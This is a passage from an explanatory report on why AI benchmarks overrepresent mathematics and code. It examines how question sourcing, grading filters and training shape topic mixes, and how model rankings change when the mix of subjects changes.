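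That plateau is a problem for the defense, because buyers today mostly choose among models that are already good at coding. But the evidence for the plateau comes from a limited set of models, and newer ones might not follow the same pattern. The correlation below the plateau also doesn't show that coding skill causes business skill, since larger and better-trained models tend to improve at both.

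Sun and colleagues report a larger gap. The best system they tested, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5, scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. On their professional tasks, it scored below 50% at the easiest level and under 10% at the hardest. A score of 82% on a coding test therefore doesn't measure the share of professional work that an agent can do. But the professional tasks may be harder, and many require the agent to operate desktop programs by sight. The gap also doesn't show whether coding tests rank models correctly for other work, because the best coding model could still be the best at everything else.

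Coding tests don't represent all of programming. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) argues that a benchmark's score is evidence about the particular abilities its tasks require, not about software engineering in general. Agents' results differ between categories of work such as fixing bugs, reorganizing old code and answering questions about an unfamiliar program.

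The business school cases are the best evidence that progress on heavily tested topics carries over to others. OpenAI's models improved by about 23 percentage points on the same questions in the two years from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, although few benchmarks tested this kind of work. Patel and colleagues found that the gains were broad and not confined to calculations. Progress that developers tracked with coding and mathematics tests may well have carried over to advice about promotions and mergers. The developers may also have trained their models on plenty of business material, in which case less of the improvement carried over from coding and mathematics.

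## Why some topics are tested more than others

The mix of topics in a benchmark mostly results from practical decisions about where to find questions, how to grade the answers, who writes the questions and which ones to keep. Few test makers set out to neglect topics such as cooking or management.

### Exams and public records

Good questions take a long time to write, so test makers look for existing material. Medicine has plenty in its professional exams, while holiday planning has no such exams. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education* reviews studies in which researchers gave models board-preparation questions, sleep medicine certification questions and Taiwan's qualification exam for audiologists.

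Exams can also determine the mix of topics within a subject. In *Evaluating large language models on a highly-specialized topic, radiation oncology physics*, a medical physicist wrote 100 new questions, but took the seven categories and the number of questions in each from the American Board of Radiology's study guide. Treatment planning got 20 questions and radiation measurements got 10. Readers can see where these shares come from, which they can't for most benchmarks. But the guide is for an exam that physicists take, and they may ask a model quite different questions.

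Programming problems leave a public record, unlike a manager's decision about whom to promote, because people share code and report faults in it on GitHub. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that the problems in SWE-bench come from those reports. Automated tests can check whether a model's repair works.

### Answers that a program can check

Large benchmarks need cheap grading, and mathematics suits this best because a program can grade a short answer at almost no cost. Code is harder to grade because the program has to run it on a set of tests. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) points out that faulty code can pass if the tests miss the fault, and that good code can fail because of a formatting problem. Travel advice and philosophical essays need a person or another language model to judge them, which costs more and leaves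 more room for disagreement.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, shows how grading requirements can shape a broad test. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created it after leading models passed 90% on MMLU. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that 24% of the questions are multiple choice and the rest require a short answer that matches the key. They banned open-ended questions and questions that depend on subjective interpretation.

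The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives the resulting mix:

| Subject group | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% |
| Physics | 9% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% |
| Chemistry | 7% |
| Engineering | 4% |
| Other | 9% |

Humanities and social science make up a far smaller share of HLE than of MMLU, although both tests were designed for broad coverage. HLE's ban on open-ended questions still allows some humanities questions, such as translating an inscription on a Roman tombstone or identifying which syllables in a psalm end in a consonant. But a philosopher could submit only a question with a definite answer, such as what follows from a set of axioms, and not one about whether an argument is convincing.

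Some of the 41% was deliberate, so the rules can't account for all of it. Phan and colleagues say HLE emphasizes "world-class mathematics problems", which they regard as a test of reasoning useful in many fields.

### Contributors and their fields

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote questions for HLE. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question, which is a much stronger incentive for an academic than for someone like a chef.

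Contributors also chose the subject label for each question. Phan and colleagues' list of the most popular subjects includes chess, art history and classical ballet but not cooking or travel. The organizers welcomed questions based on contributors' own experiments, to test knowledge that is hard to find online. Those questions can only cover fields the contributors do research in.

Mathematicians may have been especially well placed to contribute, since they are used to writing hard problems with short answers. Testing this would require knowing how many people in each field heard about the project and how many took part. The habits of individual question writers also affected SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

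### Keeping only what models fail

Before submitting a question to HLE, contributors had to test it on leading models of 2024, using six models for text questions and four for questions with an image. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question qualified if at most one model answered correctly, to allow for a lucky guess.

The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Human reviewers and organizers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, then to the public set of 2,500 and a private set.

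A filter like this changes the mix whenever models fail more often in some subjects than in others. If s_d is a subject's share of the submitted questions and f_d is the fraction of them that models fail, then

share after filtering = s_d × f_d / Σ (s_i × f_i)

where the sum is over all subjects. Suppose that people submit 500 mathematics questions and 500 law questions, and that models fail 30% of the mathematics and 10% of the law. The filter keeps 150 mathematics questions and 50 law questions, so mathematics goes from half of the test to three quarters. A subject in which models fail nothing disappears, however often people ask about it.

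The totals for HLE aren't enough to determine whether its filter raised or lowered the share of mathematics, because that depends on how many questions people tried in each subject. Models already strong in mathematics would have eliminated many of the easier problems, but a mathematician could probably keep making a problem harder until the models failed.

The filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly counts as having failed. Human review caught only some of these, since reviewers didn't have to fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After several rounds of corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the answers to 15.4% of the public questions and about 18% of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. Some of the apparent difficulty in these subjects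 may come from disputed answers, though disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong.

Another filter removed questions that were too easy to look up. When a model missed a question without a search tool but got it right with one, the organizers checked the question by hand and deleted it if the answer was easy to find. This filter disfavors practical knowledge, much of which is useful because someone has written it down. ORQA's questions about occupational rules, which all come from published documents, would be at high risk of deletion.

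The text-only version of HLE, for models that can't process images, has a larger share of mathematics than the full test, because about 95% of the mathematics questions need no image, compared with about 80% of the others. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 976 mathematics questions in the text-only version, or 45.2% of the total.

The large share of mathematics questions has a large effect on the aggregate score. On the text-only questions, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5%. About 4.3 points of that 4.9-point lead come from mathematics, where o3-mini scored 18.6% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.1%. In the humanities, o3-mini trailed 5.2% to 10.4%. If the eight subject groups counted equally, o3-mini's overall lead would shrink to 1.5 points, at 10.0% to 8.5%.

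The filter for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) selected questions that were hard for models in 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 HLE questions from September 2026. If the organizers repeated the process with current models, they would keep different questions, and the mix of topics would probably change.

### Keeping only what has a good source

A filter's effect is much easier to measure when the mix of topics is known before and after filtering, as in *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 1.7 billion statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and searched 316 language editions of Wikipedia for evidence. After combining equivalent statements, they found evidence for 68% of the resulting facts.

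Some of this evidence is more reliable than the rest. The strict version of FactNet keeps a fact only if a Wikipedia article supports it with a link to the right subject or with an entry in an infobox, the panel of key facts beside many articles. In a human check, 97% of the link matches and 94% of the infobox matches were correct, compared with 89% of matches based on dates, numbers and other text. The strict filter keeps about 77% of the facts that have any evidence, but it doesn't treat all topics alike:

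| Topic | Share before the filter | Share after the filter | Facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 21.5% | 26.2% | 94% |
| Living things other than people | 5.9% | 6.4% | 84% |
| People | 28.4% | 26.1% | 71% |
| Events | 3.8% | 3.1% | 63% |
| Creative works | 6.7% | 5.2% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the published shares and totals. Places pass the filter often because articles about towns usually have standardized infoboxes. A benchmark maker who used the strict version to avoid errors would therefore get proportionally more geography and fewer books and films without choosing to. The filter also raised the share of men among the people from 77.2% to 79.1%.

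The filter shifts the mix of topics moderately, but the choice of source matters more. People, places and organizations already accounted for 58% of the facts before the strict filter. Shen and colleagues advise benchmark makers to report results with and without the filter, and separately by topic.

### When tests guide training

The mix of topics in benchmarks may also affect what models become good at. If developers concentrate on what they can measure, models should improve fastest in the domains with the most tests. A model could then appear to be improving at everything when it was mainly improving at mathematics and code.

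Reinforcement learning (RL) is likely one reason some topics are tested more than others. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Both this kind of training and cheap benchmarks need automatic scoring. *GlyphBench* (2026) calls mathematics and code "common RL domains". In its experiments, a model trained on 100 hard mathematics problems improved quickly and then leveled off, while one trained on 100 coding problems learned more slowly and less steadily.

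Training of this kind raises scores on similar problems. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on separate categories of reasoning tasks and found gains within every category it tested, from 6.3% in arithmetic to 11.7% in algebra. Each evaluation used only 50 problems, so the exact size of each gain is uncertain.

It is harder to show that benchmarks cause the imbalance. Developers would have good reasons to train on code even if no benchmark for it existed, because programs can check the results and customers pay for the skill. We would expect fast progress in a heavily tested domain whether developers were pursuing scores or training where training is easiest.

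### Does training on mathematics and code carry over?

The imbalance would matter less if training on mathematics and code improved everything else. Some experiments are encouraging. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training improved puzzle solving, and that code training raised scores on most tests outside programming when the model had already learned to follow instructions. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, models trained to choose the best of several solutions to mathematics problems also got better at choosing code.

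But skills don't always carry over in both directions. In the same experiments, practice at choosing code did little for mathematics. *Can One Domain Help Others?* found that mathematics training often made models worse at coding. The two results on mathematics and code may differ because choosing among finished solutions is a different task from writing one. Code training also hurt a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, partly because the model became so rigid in its format that the grading program couldn't find its answers to other questions. This formatting problem matters to users, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model reasoned worse.

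*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) provides the clearest evidence against relying on transfer between domains. It compared six domains and found that models improved substantially at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains, but gained little in logic, simulation and tasks involving tables unless they trained on them directly. The paper attributes this to models' existing deep knowledge of mathematics, code and science, which almost any reasoning practice helps bring out. If so, the domains that most need improvement are the least likely to benefit from training on others. However, training on an even mix of all six improved general reasoning with little apparent interference, so developers could add neglected domains without losing much performance in the rest.

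*Breaking Barriers* (2025) offers a reason why transfer might be uneven. It labeled the steps in models' reasoning by type and compared how often each type occurred in different domains, using the Jeffreys divergence:

J = Σ (p_i − q_i) × ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i and q_i are the shares of step type i in the two domains. The result is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-intensive tasks. Habits learned from code may therefore help little with questions that depend on knowledge. This is only suggestive, since similar reasoning steps don't guarantee transfer. A model that reasons perfectly about a legal question can still get it wrong if it doesn't know the law.

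Several of these experiments used small models, and the largest models may generalize better. The experiments also measured transfer mainly with tasks that a program can grade, such as puzzles and tables. They are therefore weak evidence about whether mathematics training improves advice on a family quarrel or a holiday.

### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, believe there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results, where progress has been rapid. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

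The rejections are good evidence that those agents could not yet do publishable research on their own. They don't show that the gap is growing, which would take repeated measurements on both kinds of task. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models. The size of the gap is also hard to measure, because writing a research paper may simply be harder than a typical verifiable task.

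Models have improved steadily on the business school cases, even though many of those questions call for judgment about people and strategy. But the grader could check those answers against the instructors' solutions, and no such solutions exist for original research.

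## How much rankings change when the mix changes

A skewed mix distorts a ranking only if models' relative strengths vary by topic. Researchers have measured this variation mainly by sorting exam-style questions into subjects and Arena votes into topics.

### Fifteen models in six subject groups

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* gives the scores of 15 open-weight models on 32,954 English and 21,541 Korean items from BenchHub. When the models are ranked separately in each of the six broad subject groups, the median difference between a model's best and worst rank in English is 5 positions. For example, Qwen3-14B ranks 4th in science and 12th in art and sports, while Mistral Small ranks 10th in science and 2nd in art and sports.

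The developers also grouped the same items by skill and by whether they concern a particular culture. The median difference between a model's best and worst rank was 3 positions across the skill groups and 2 across the cultural groups. This difference tends to grow with the number of groups, and there are six subject groups but only three skill groups and two cultural ones, so the results don't show that subject matters more than skill.

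Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and 31 of these pairs (29.5%) change order when the models are ranked on art and sports instead of science. The rankings for these two subjects differ by an unusually large amount. In the published scores, 18 pairs (17%) change order between science and the category of humanities and social sciences.

Some of the 31 reversals are too small to mean much. For example, Qwen3-30B leads Mistral Small by 11.5 points in science but trails it by only 0.1 in art and sports. In 15 of the 31 pairs, or about one in seven of all pairs, each model leads by at least three points in its better subject. Chance is unlikely to explain many of these. Even with only 1,000 items in a subject, a score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and some leads are much larger, such as Mistral Small's 15-point lead over Qwen3-14B in art and sports.

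Ranks within the finer subjects are much less reliable. Every sculpture score is a multiple of one fourteenth, so that subject probably has just 14 items.

Labeling errors probably hide reversals more often than they create them. When the developers deliberately corrupted 30% of the subject labels, the share of reversed pairs fell from 29.5% to between 15.6% and 18.8%. Wrong labels blend the subjects together, which makes the rankings more alike.

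### Close models with different strengths

Two models can have nearly the same aggregate score and still differ a lot by subject. The profile gap measures this by averaging the absolute differences between two models' accuracies in each domain. Among English pairs within 5 points of each other overall, the median overall gap was 1.24 points and the median profile gap across subjects was 4.70. The largest profile gap was 8.46.

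The two best models in the experiment happen to be a typical case. Both belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 series:

| Subject group | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-Next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and sports | 61.0 | 66.2 | −5.2 |
| Culture | 64.7 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| Humanities and social science | 69.8 | 72.3 | −2.5 |
| Science | 82.9 | 81.6 | +1.3 |
| Social intelligence | 53.2 | 57.7 | −4.5 |
| Technology | 84.7 | 75.1 | +9.6 |
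| Average with equal shares | 69.4 | 70.5 | −1.1 |

The six gaps average 4.7 points in absolute value. Qwen3-Next leads when all six groups have equal shares. Qwen3-30B takes the lead once technology's share exceeds 25%, with the other five groups splitting the rest equally.

A profile gap will always look larger than an overall gap, for two reasons. It can't be smaller than the gap between the two models' per-domain averages, and it ignores the signs of the differences, so chance differences add up instead of canceling. Two equally good models that each got about 60% right on 1,000 items per group could show a profile gap of about 1.7 points by chance alone. Most of the profile gap of 4.70 is probably real, but comparing it with the overall gap of 1.24 exaggerates how much the aggregate score hides.

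A real difference in scores may also have little to do with the topic. Qwen3-30B's lead in technology comes largely from items labeled "AI", where it scores 87.5% and Qwen3-Next scores 51.8%. On coding, biomedicine and information technology, the two are within 1.5 points of each other. Oddly, some larger models score well below smaller ones from the same family. On the AI items, Google's Gemma 3 scores 58.4% in its 4-billion-parameter version and 40.8% in its 12-billion-parameter version. On coding, Qwen3-4B scores 66.4% and Qwen3-32B scores 27.8%.

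The larger models' lower scores in these subjects are more likely due to the format of their answers than to knowing less. For most items, the models had to put the final answer in a marked box, and they got no credit if the scoring software couldn't find it. In the first Korean results, the software failed to find an answer in 98% of the smaller Gemma model's responses, compared with 13% in English. After the developers improved the Korean software, the failures fell to about 1%, and the new rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones. Format therefore hardly affected the Korean rankings as a whole, but it could still explain strange results in a single subject.

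### Changing the whole mix

Ranking models on one subject gives that subject all the weight, and few people want such a test. The developers also tried four more realistic mixes, using sets of 1,000 items. The first mix was drawn at random from the whole pool, the second gave the six groups equal shares, the third matched the subject mix of Arena prompts, and the fourth matched that of MixEval, a benchmark designed to match the questions of real users. The developers repeated the draws 100 times.

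On average, an English model's score differed by 3.39 points between its best mix and its worst. The figure for Korean was 4.95 points. The published English scores show that most of this movement was common to all the models:

| Mix | Average of the 15 models | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 60.8% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| Equal shares | 57.5% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| MixEval | 59.2% | 72.0% | 70.7% |
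| Chatbot Arena | 60.4% | 72.7% | 74.4% |

The average of all 15 models moves by 3.3 points, almost as much as a typical model's own score does. Giving topics equal shares makes the test harder because it puts more weight on social intelligence and on art and sports, where most models do badly. This shift in the average affects comparisons between scores from different mixes, but it can't change the order of models that take the same test.

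The order changes somewhat between mixes. Qwen3-30B ranks first under the Arena mix, where its lead probably depends on those peculiar AI items, and second under the other three. In the published averages, no English model moves more than three places between mixes, and the last five models stay in the same order.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compares each model's ranks under one mix with its ranks under another, which makes 90 comparisons for 15 models and six pairs of mixes. The ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of comparisons in English and 54.4% in Korean. Statistical significance shows only that a shift exists, not that it is large enough to matter to somebody choosing a model. With 100 repetitions a test can detect a very small shift, and more repetitions would make even smaller ones significant.

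With only one test of 1,000 items, chance is the bigger problem in the middle of the table. The models ranked third to eighth under the random draw are only about 2 points apart, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

### The legal chatbot

A test for a narrower purpose may need a more unusual mix of subjects. The developers made custom tests for five imaginary products, including an English legal chatbot. Qwen3-Next ranked first when all subjects had equal shares, but under the legal chatbot's mix Qwen3-30B came first with 70.7%, ahead of Qwen3-Next with 69.8%.

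Qwen3-30B's lead over Qwen3-Next on the custom score comes from general reasoning rather than law. The score is the plain average of three sets of items. The first set is about law, the second contains items on any subject that require reasoning, and the third contains items on any subject that require free-form answers. Qwen3-Next leads by 66.8% to 63.8% on the law items, and Qwen3-30B leads by 74.4% to 68.2% on reasoning. The totals imply that the two are about level on free-form answers. On law alone, Llama 3 70B would have ranked first with 67.7%, and Qwen3-30B would have ranked fifth.

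The custom test is a weak example of how a change of *topic* affects the choice of model, because two-thirds of the score comes from items chosen without regard to law. That doesn't make the test wrong, since a legal chatbot has to reason, and someone building one might care more about reasoning than about a few points on law questions.

The leader also changed in one of the other four cases, a Korean counseling assistant, where Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-Next by 0.6 points. Both new leaders were ahead by less than a point, so a company would lose little by choosing the second-best model in either case and could reasonably decide on price instead.

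### Rankings by topic on Arena

Votes show larger changes. Jung and colleagues calculated win rates for the 53 models in their 2025 sample of Arena votes, leaving out ties. They then compared the ranking within each of their 53 middle-level topics with the overall ranking:

| Topic | Rank correlation with the overall list |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | Over 0.93 |
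| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web frontend (the visible part of websites) | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues used a language model to explain why users had preferred the winning answers, and the explanation it produced was that Claude handled structured data correctly and precisely. This is plausible, but it is a guess about why users voted as they did.

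Small samples account for some of the variation. If the decisive votes were spread evenly, each model would have about 70 per topic, and a win rate based on 70 votes has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. But the votes are spread very unevenly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) sorts the same data into broader topics and finds between 589 and 37,478 decisive votes in each. In the smallest of these topics, a typical model would have only 22 votes.

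Data processing has the lowest of 53 correlations, and the most extreme result in a long list is usually partly due to luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for three models from one company rising together. A raw win rate also depends on which opponents a model happened to face, and differences between opponents even out less over 70 votes than over thousands.

To reduce noise, Jung and colleagues smoothed the win rates, which pulls results from small samples toward a more typical value. If that value was each model's overall win rate, rankings on small topics would resemble the overall ranking partly because of the smoothing. This might help explain the high correlation for home maintenance, which is not a popular topic on the site.

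MiniMax-M1's rise from 19th overall to 1st in mathematics is far too large to be due to chance. Its win rate in mathematics was more than eight standard errors higher than its win rate on other topics. Across the 2,809 combinations of 53 models and 53 topics, chance should produce a handful of differences above three standard errors, but none close to eight.

Voters' taste may explain the last few places of that rise. When Jung and colleagues checked the mathematical answers, MiniMax-M1 ranked 4th for accuracy. Voters picked a winner 56% of the time even when both answers were correct, so they must have been judging more than correctness. The winning answers were often concise, but nearly as many gave more than the minimum explanation. Jung and colleagues suggest that MiniMax-M1 did well because its answers were short and clearly structured and showed their working.

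Voters' taste probably matters more on political and historical disputes, where people disagree about what a good answer is. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, ranked 16 places lower on these topics than it did overall, though the lower ranking is based on few votes.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calculates how uncertain each rank is for ten models from the same Arena data, using the site's own tags, such as "code", "math" and "creativity". Most of the ranks are very uncertain. In mathematics, six of the ten models have a 95% interval that includes first place. Mistral's model ranks second for "creativity" and last for "creative writing", and it is hard to see how both could be true.

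Even so, a few differences are clear. Grok-4 ranks last on prompts with the tags typical of complex coding and first on prompts with the tags typical of creative work, and neither interval includes any other rank. Qwen-Max falls from 2nd in coding (interval 1st to 3rd) to 9th in creative work (4th to 10th). A company that wanted a model for writing advertisements could make a bad choice by looking at coding votes. These estimates assume that each tag changes a model's rating by a fixed amount, whatever other tags the prompt has, and the real effects may be less regular.

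### How often close models swap by chance

Random changes in how questions are weighted can also change rankings, which can be mistaken for an effect of the mix. In an earlier study, published in 2024, Ailem and colleagues compared 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks. They gave every question a random weight, recalculated the scores, and repeated this 100,000 times. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, a model's score could change by up to 10%, and the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings. On CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarizing news, there were almost no reversals.

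These random weights are unrelated to topic, and they make a model's score vary by almost exactly its ordinary standard error. ANLI has 1,200 questions, so the score of a model with 70% accuracy would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 scores would be roughly 11 points apart. The changes of up to 10% are therefore about what chance would produce, and two models that swap places in half of the weightings are tied.

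Ailem and colleagues also tried weights based on patterns in the results. They grouped questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong. One method was to count only one typical question from each group. Some models moved by as many as five places. Counting so few questions also makes a test noisier, so the new weights are not the only cause of those moves.

On the summarization test, models tended to perform similarly on texts about similar things, such as the economy. On ANLI, the question writers' notes on why models failed predicted which questions models would fail together, but the wording of the questions didn't. One reason in the notes was that a model couldn't add up numbers. That weakness could affect questions about cooking, tax and medicine alike, so sorting the questions by topic might not reveal it.

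In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) measured how often close models change order when the mix of topics stays fixed. They took pairs of models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, whose scores were within one point of each other. They scored these models on half of the questions, weighted to preserve each subject's share and the balance of easy and hard questions. When they chose the half at random, 16% of the close pairs on MMLU changed order. Across five benchmarks, the figure ranged from 11% to 35%.

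Another experiment kept only the questions that favored particular model families least, after allowing for the models' abilities. On MMLU, this changed the order of 41% of the close pairs of models, although the subject shares and difficulty stayed the same. The choice of questions within a subject can therefore reverse a close ranking as easily as a change in the mix of subjects can. Among all pairs, close or not, only 2.5% to 4.2% changed order in these experiments. The two changes of leader in BenchHub's custom tests, by 0.9 and 0.6 points, are small enough that a different selection of questions might have undone them.

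### Whether newer models differ as much

The BenchHub experiment used open-weight models well behind today's best, and the Arena votes date from mid-2025, so the specific rankings are out of date. The size of the effect may also have changed, because many of BenchHub's items come from saturated tests such as MMLU, on which leading models have little room to change rank.

Harder tests still show differences between recent models. On Dual Exam, one of GPT 5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores higher on physical tasks and the other scores higher on social tasks. Both gaps are larger than any in the table of Qwen models except the technology gap.

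*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such weaknesses last. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote questions for one another in six domains, such as code, natural science and the humanities. Three other models checked the questions and graded the answers over 3,600 rounds. Once a model had failed a question in a domain, it failed 18.3% of later questions that a different model wrote in that domain, compared with 3.6% where it had no earlier failure.

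Part of that difference would appear even if no model had a weakness specific to a topic, because a model that is worse at everything will have more early failures and more later ones. The ten models varied widely, answering between 64.7% and 98.6% of questions correctly. The five most accurate all scored between 96.0% and 98.6%, so changing the mix could have moved their scores by only a few points. Chen and colleagues found that the broad ranking stayed the same when they balanced the domains. But all six domains are academic or technical, with no everyday topics such as cooking or travel.

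## Why many rankings stay the same

A model that does well in one domain usually does well in others, which limits how much changing the mix of topics can change its rank. Chen and colleagues checked this in LivingArena by comparing two rankings of ten models. The first came from a tournament in which the models writing the questions chose their own topics. The second combined, with equal weights, the results of six tournaments that were each restricted to one domain. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.976, and no model moved by more than one place.

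Rankings within single domains varied much more. GPT-5.2 came first in humanities and social science but ninth or tenth in the other five domains. Its first place probably has little to do with knowledge of the humanities, because LivingArena's ratings also penalize models for writing flawed questions. In that domain, judges rejected 14.4% of the questions, while only 1.4% led to a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 was first or second in all six domains, so weighting the domains equally was unlikely to displace it.

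### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained this. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same idea to language models.

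Factor analysis is a method for finding such dimensions. In its simplest form, it treats each score as the sum of two parts:

score of model i in domain d = b_d × g_i + u_i,d

Here g_i is the model's position on the general factor, and b_d is the domain's loading, or how strongly scores in that domain depend on the factor. The last term, u_i,d, is the remainder, which includes special strengths and chance. The method finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between domains. If one factor can't reproduce them well, researchers add more.

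Principal component analysis is a closely related method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most among models. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, and r is positive, this first component accounts for the following share of the total variance:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For 12 tests with a correlation of 0.79, the share is 81%. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 1/12, or about 8%.

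Averaging over many domains makes rankings even more stable, because special strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out while the general factor doesn't. Suppose two exams cover ten equally weighted domains each and have no domain in common. If every pair of domains has correlation r and scores are equally spread out in each, the correlation between the two exams is

r / (0.1 + 0.9 × r)

With r = 0.73, this is 0.96. Two exams that don't share a single subject can therefore rank models almost identically.

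A general factor summarizes the correlations between test scores but does not explain them. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical pattern from the further claim that a single ability causes it. Scores could also rise together because different tests draw on overlapping skills, or because models learn from largely the same text.

### How closely subjects agree

The largest set of results comes from MMLU. Xie and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of its 56 subjects across 4,272 models. The correlations ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. The researchers also estimated a general trait and compared the ranking it produces with the ranking in each subject:

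| Subject | Rank correlation with the general trait |
|---|---|
| Nutrition | 1.000 |
| Philosophy | 0.999 |
| Professional law | 0.993 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.901 |
| High-school mathematics | 0.886 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

The correlations near 1 are somewhat inflated, because the method pulls each subject's estimates toward the general trait to reduce noise. College mathematics is the clear exception to these high correlations. Guessing may be part of the reason, since many models guess on difficult multiple-choice questions. A small number of questions can't be the whole explanation, because US foreign policy has only 99 questions and still has a correlation of 0.985.

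The published figures imply that the general trait accounts for an average of roughly 95% of the variance in the 56 subject traits. The first principal component of the subject traits accounts for only 37.6% of their variation, but this doesn't indicate a weak general factor. That component mainly separates mathematics and physics from other subjects, so it describes how the subjects differ from one another.

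About 98% of these 4,272 models are community variants, most of them derived from a few closely related models. Variants of the same model probably have similar strengths, so independently developed models may differ from each other more than the models in this data do.

More recent evidence comes from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took a snapshot of it on July 6, 2026, and analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 selected benchmarks. (A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort.) The benchmarks ranged from academic knowledge and scientific coding to professional tasks. The first component carried 79.4% of the variance, and a comparison with random data supported only one factor. Other samples give similar results:

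| Source | Models or configurations | Benchmarks | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The middle row comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026). For comparison, Krakauer puts the usual share in human testing at 40% to 60%.

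In ORQA, the test of occupational rules, the three leading models also kept their order when Krishnan and colleagues weighted each occupation by its total wages. Each model gained between 3.9 and 4.7 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 66.8%, GPT-5.4 at 64.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 63.4%. This is a mild test, however, because the researchers had already used total wages to decide how many questions each major group of occupations should get.

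ORQA and Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval rank models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92 across 11 models, even though ORQA consists of multiple-choice questions about rules and GDPval consists of long professional tasks.

### An index built on one factor

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number for general capability. Its publisher, the research group Epoch AI, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI cites this agreement as a reason to use one scale.

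According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the expected score changes as C moves away from D. The fitting procedure estimates all three from the published scores, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

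Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show how the slope works:

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at C = 140 | Expected score at C = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% |

The gap between the two models is much larger on ARC-AGI, but the same model leads on both benchmarks. This ordering follows from the formula, which has one capability number, C, per model and no term for topic. If the formula described models perfectly, the model with the higher C would lead on every benchmark, and changing the topic mix could not reverse the order.

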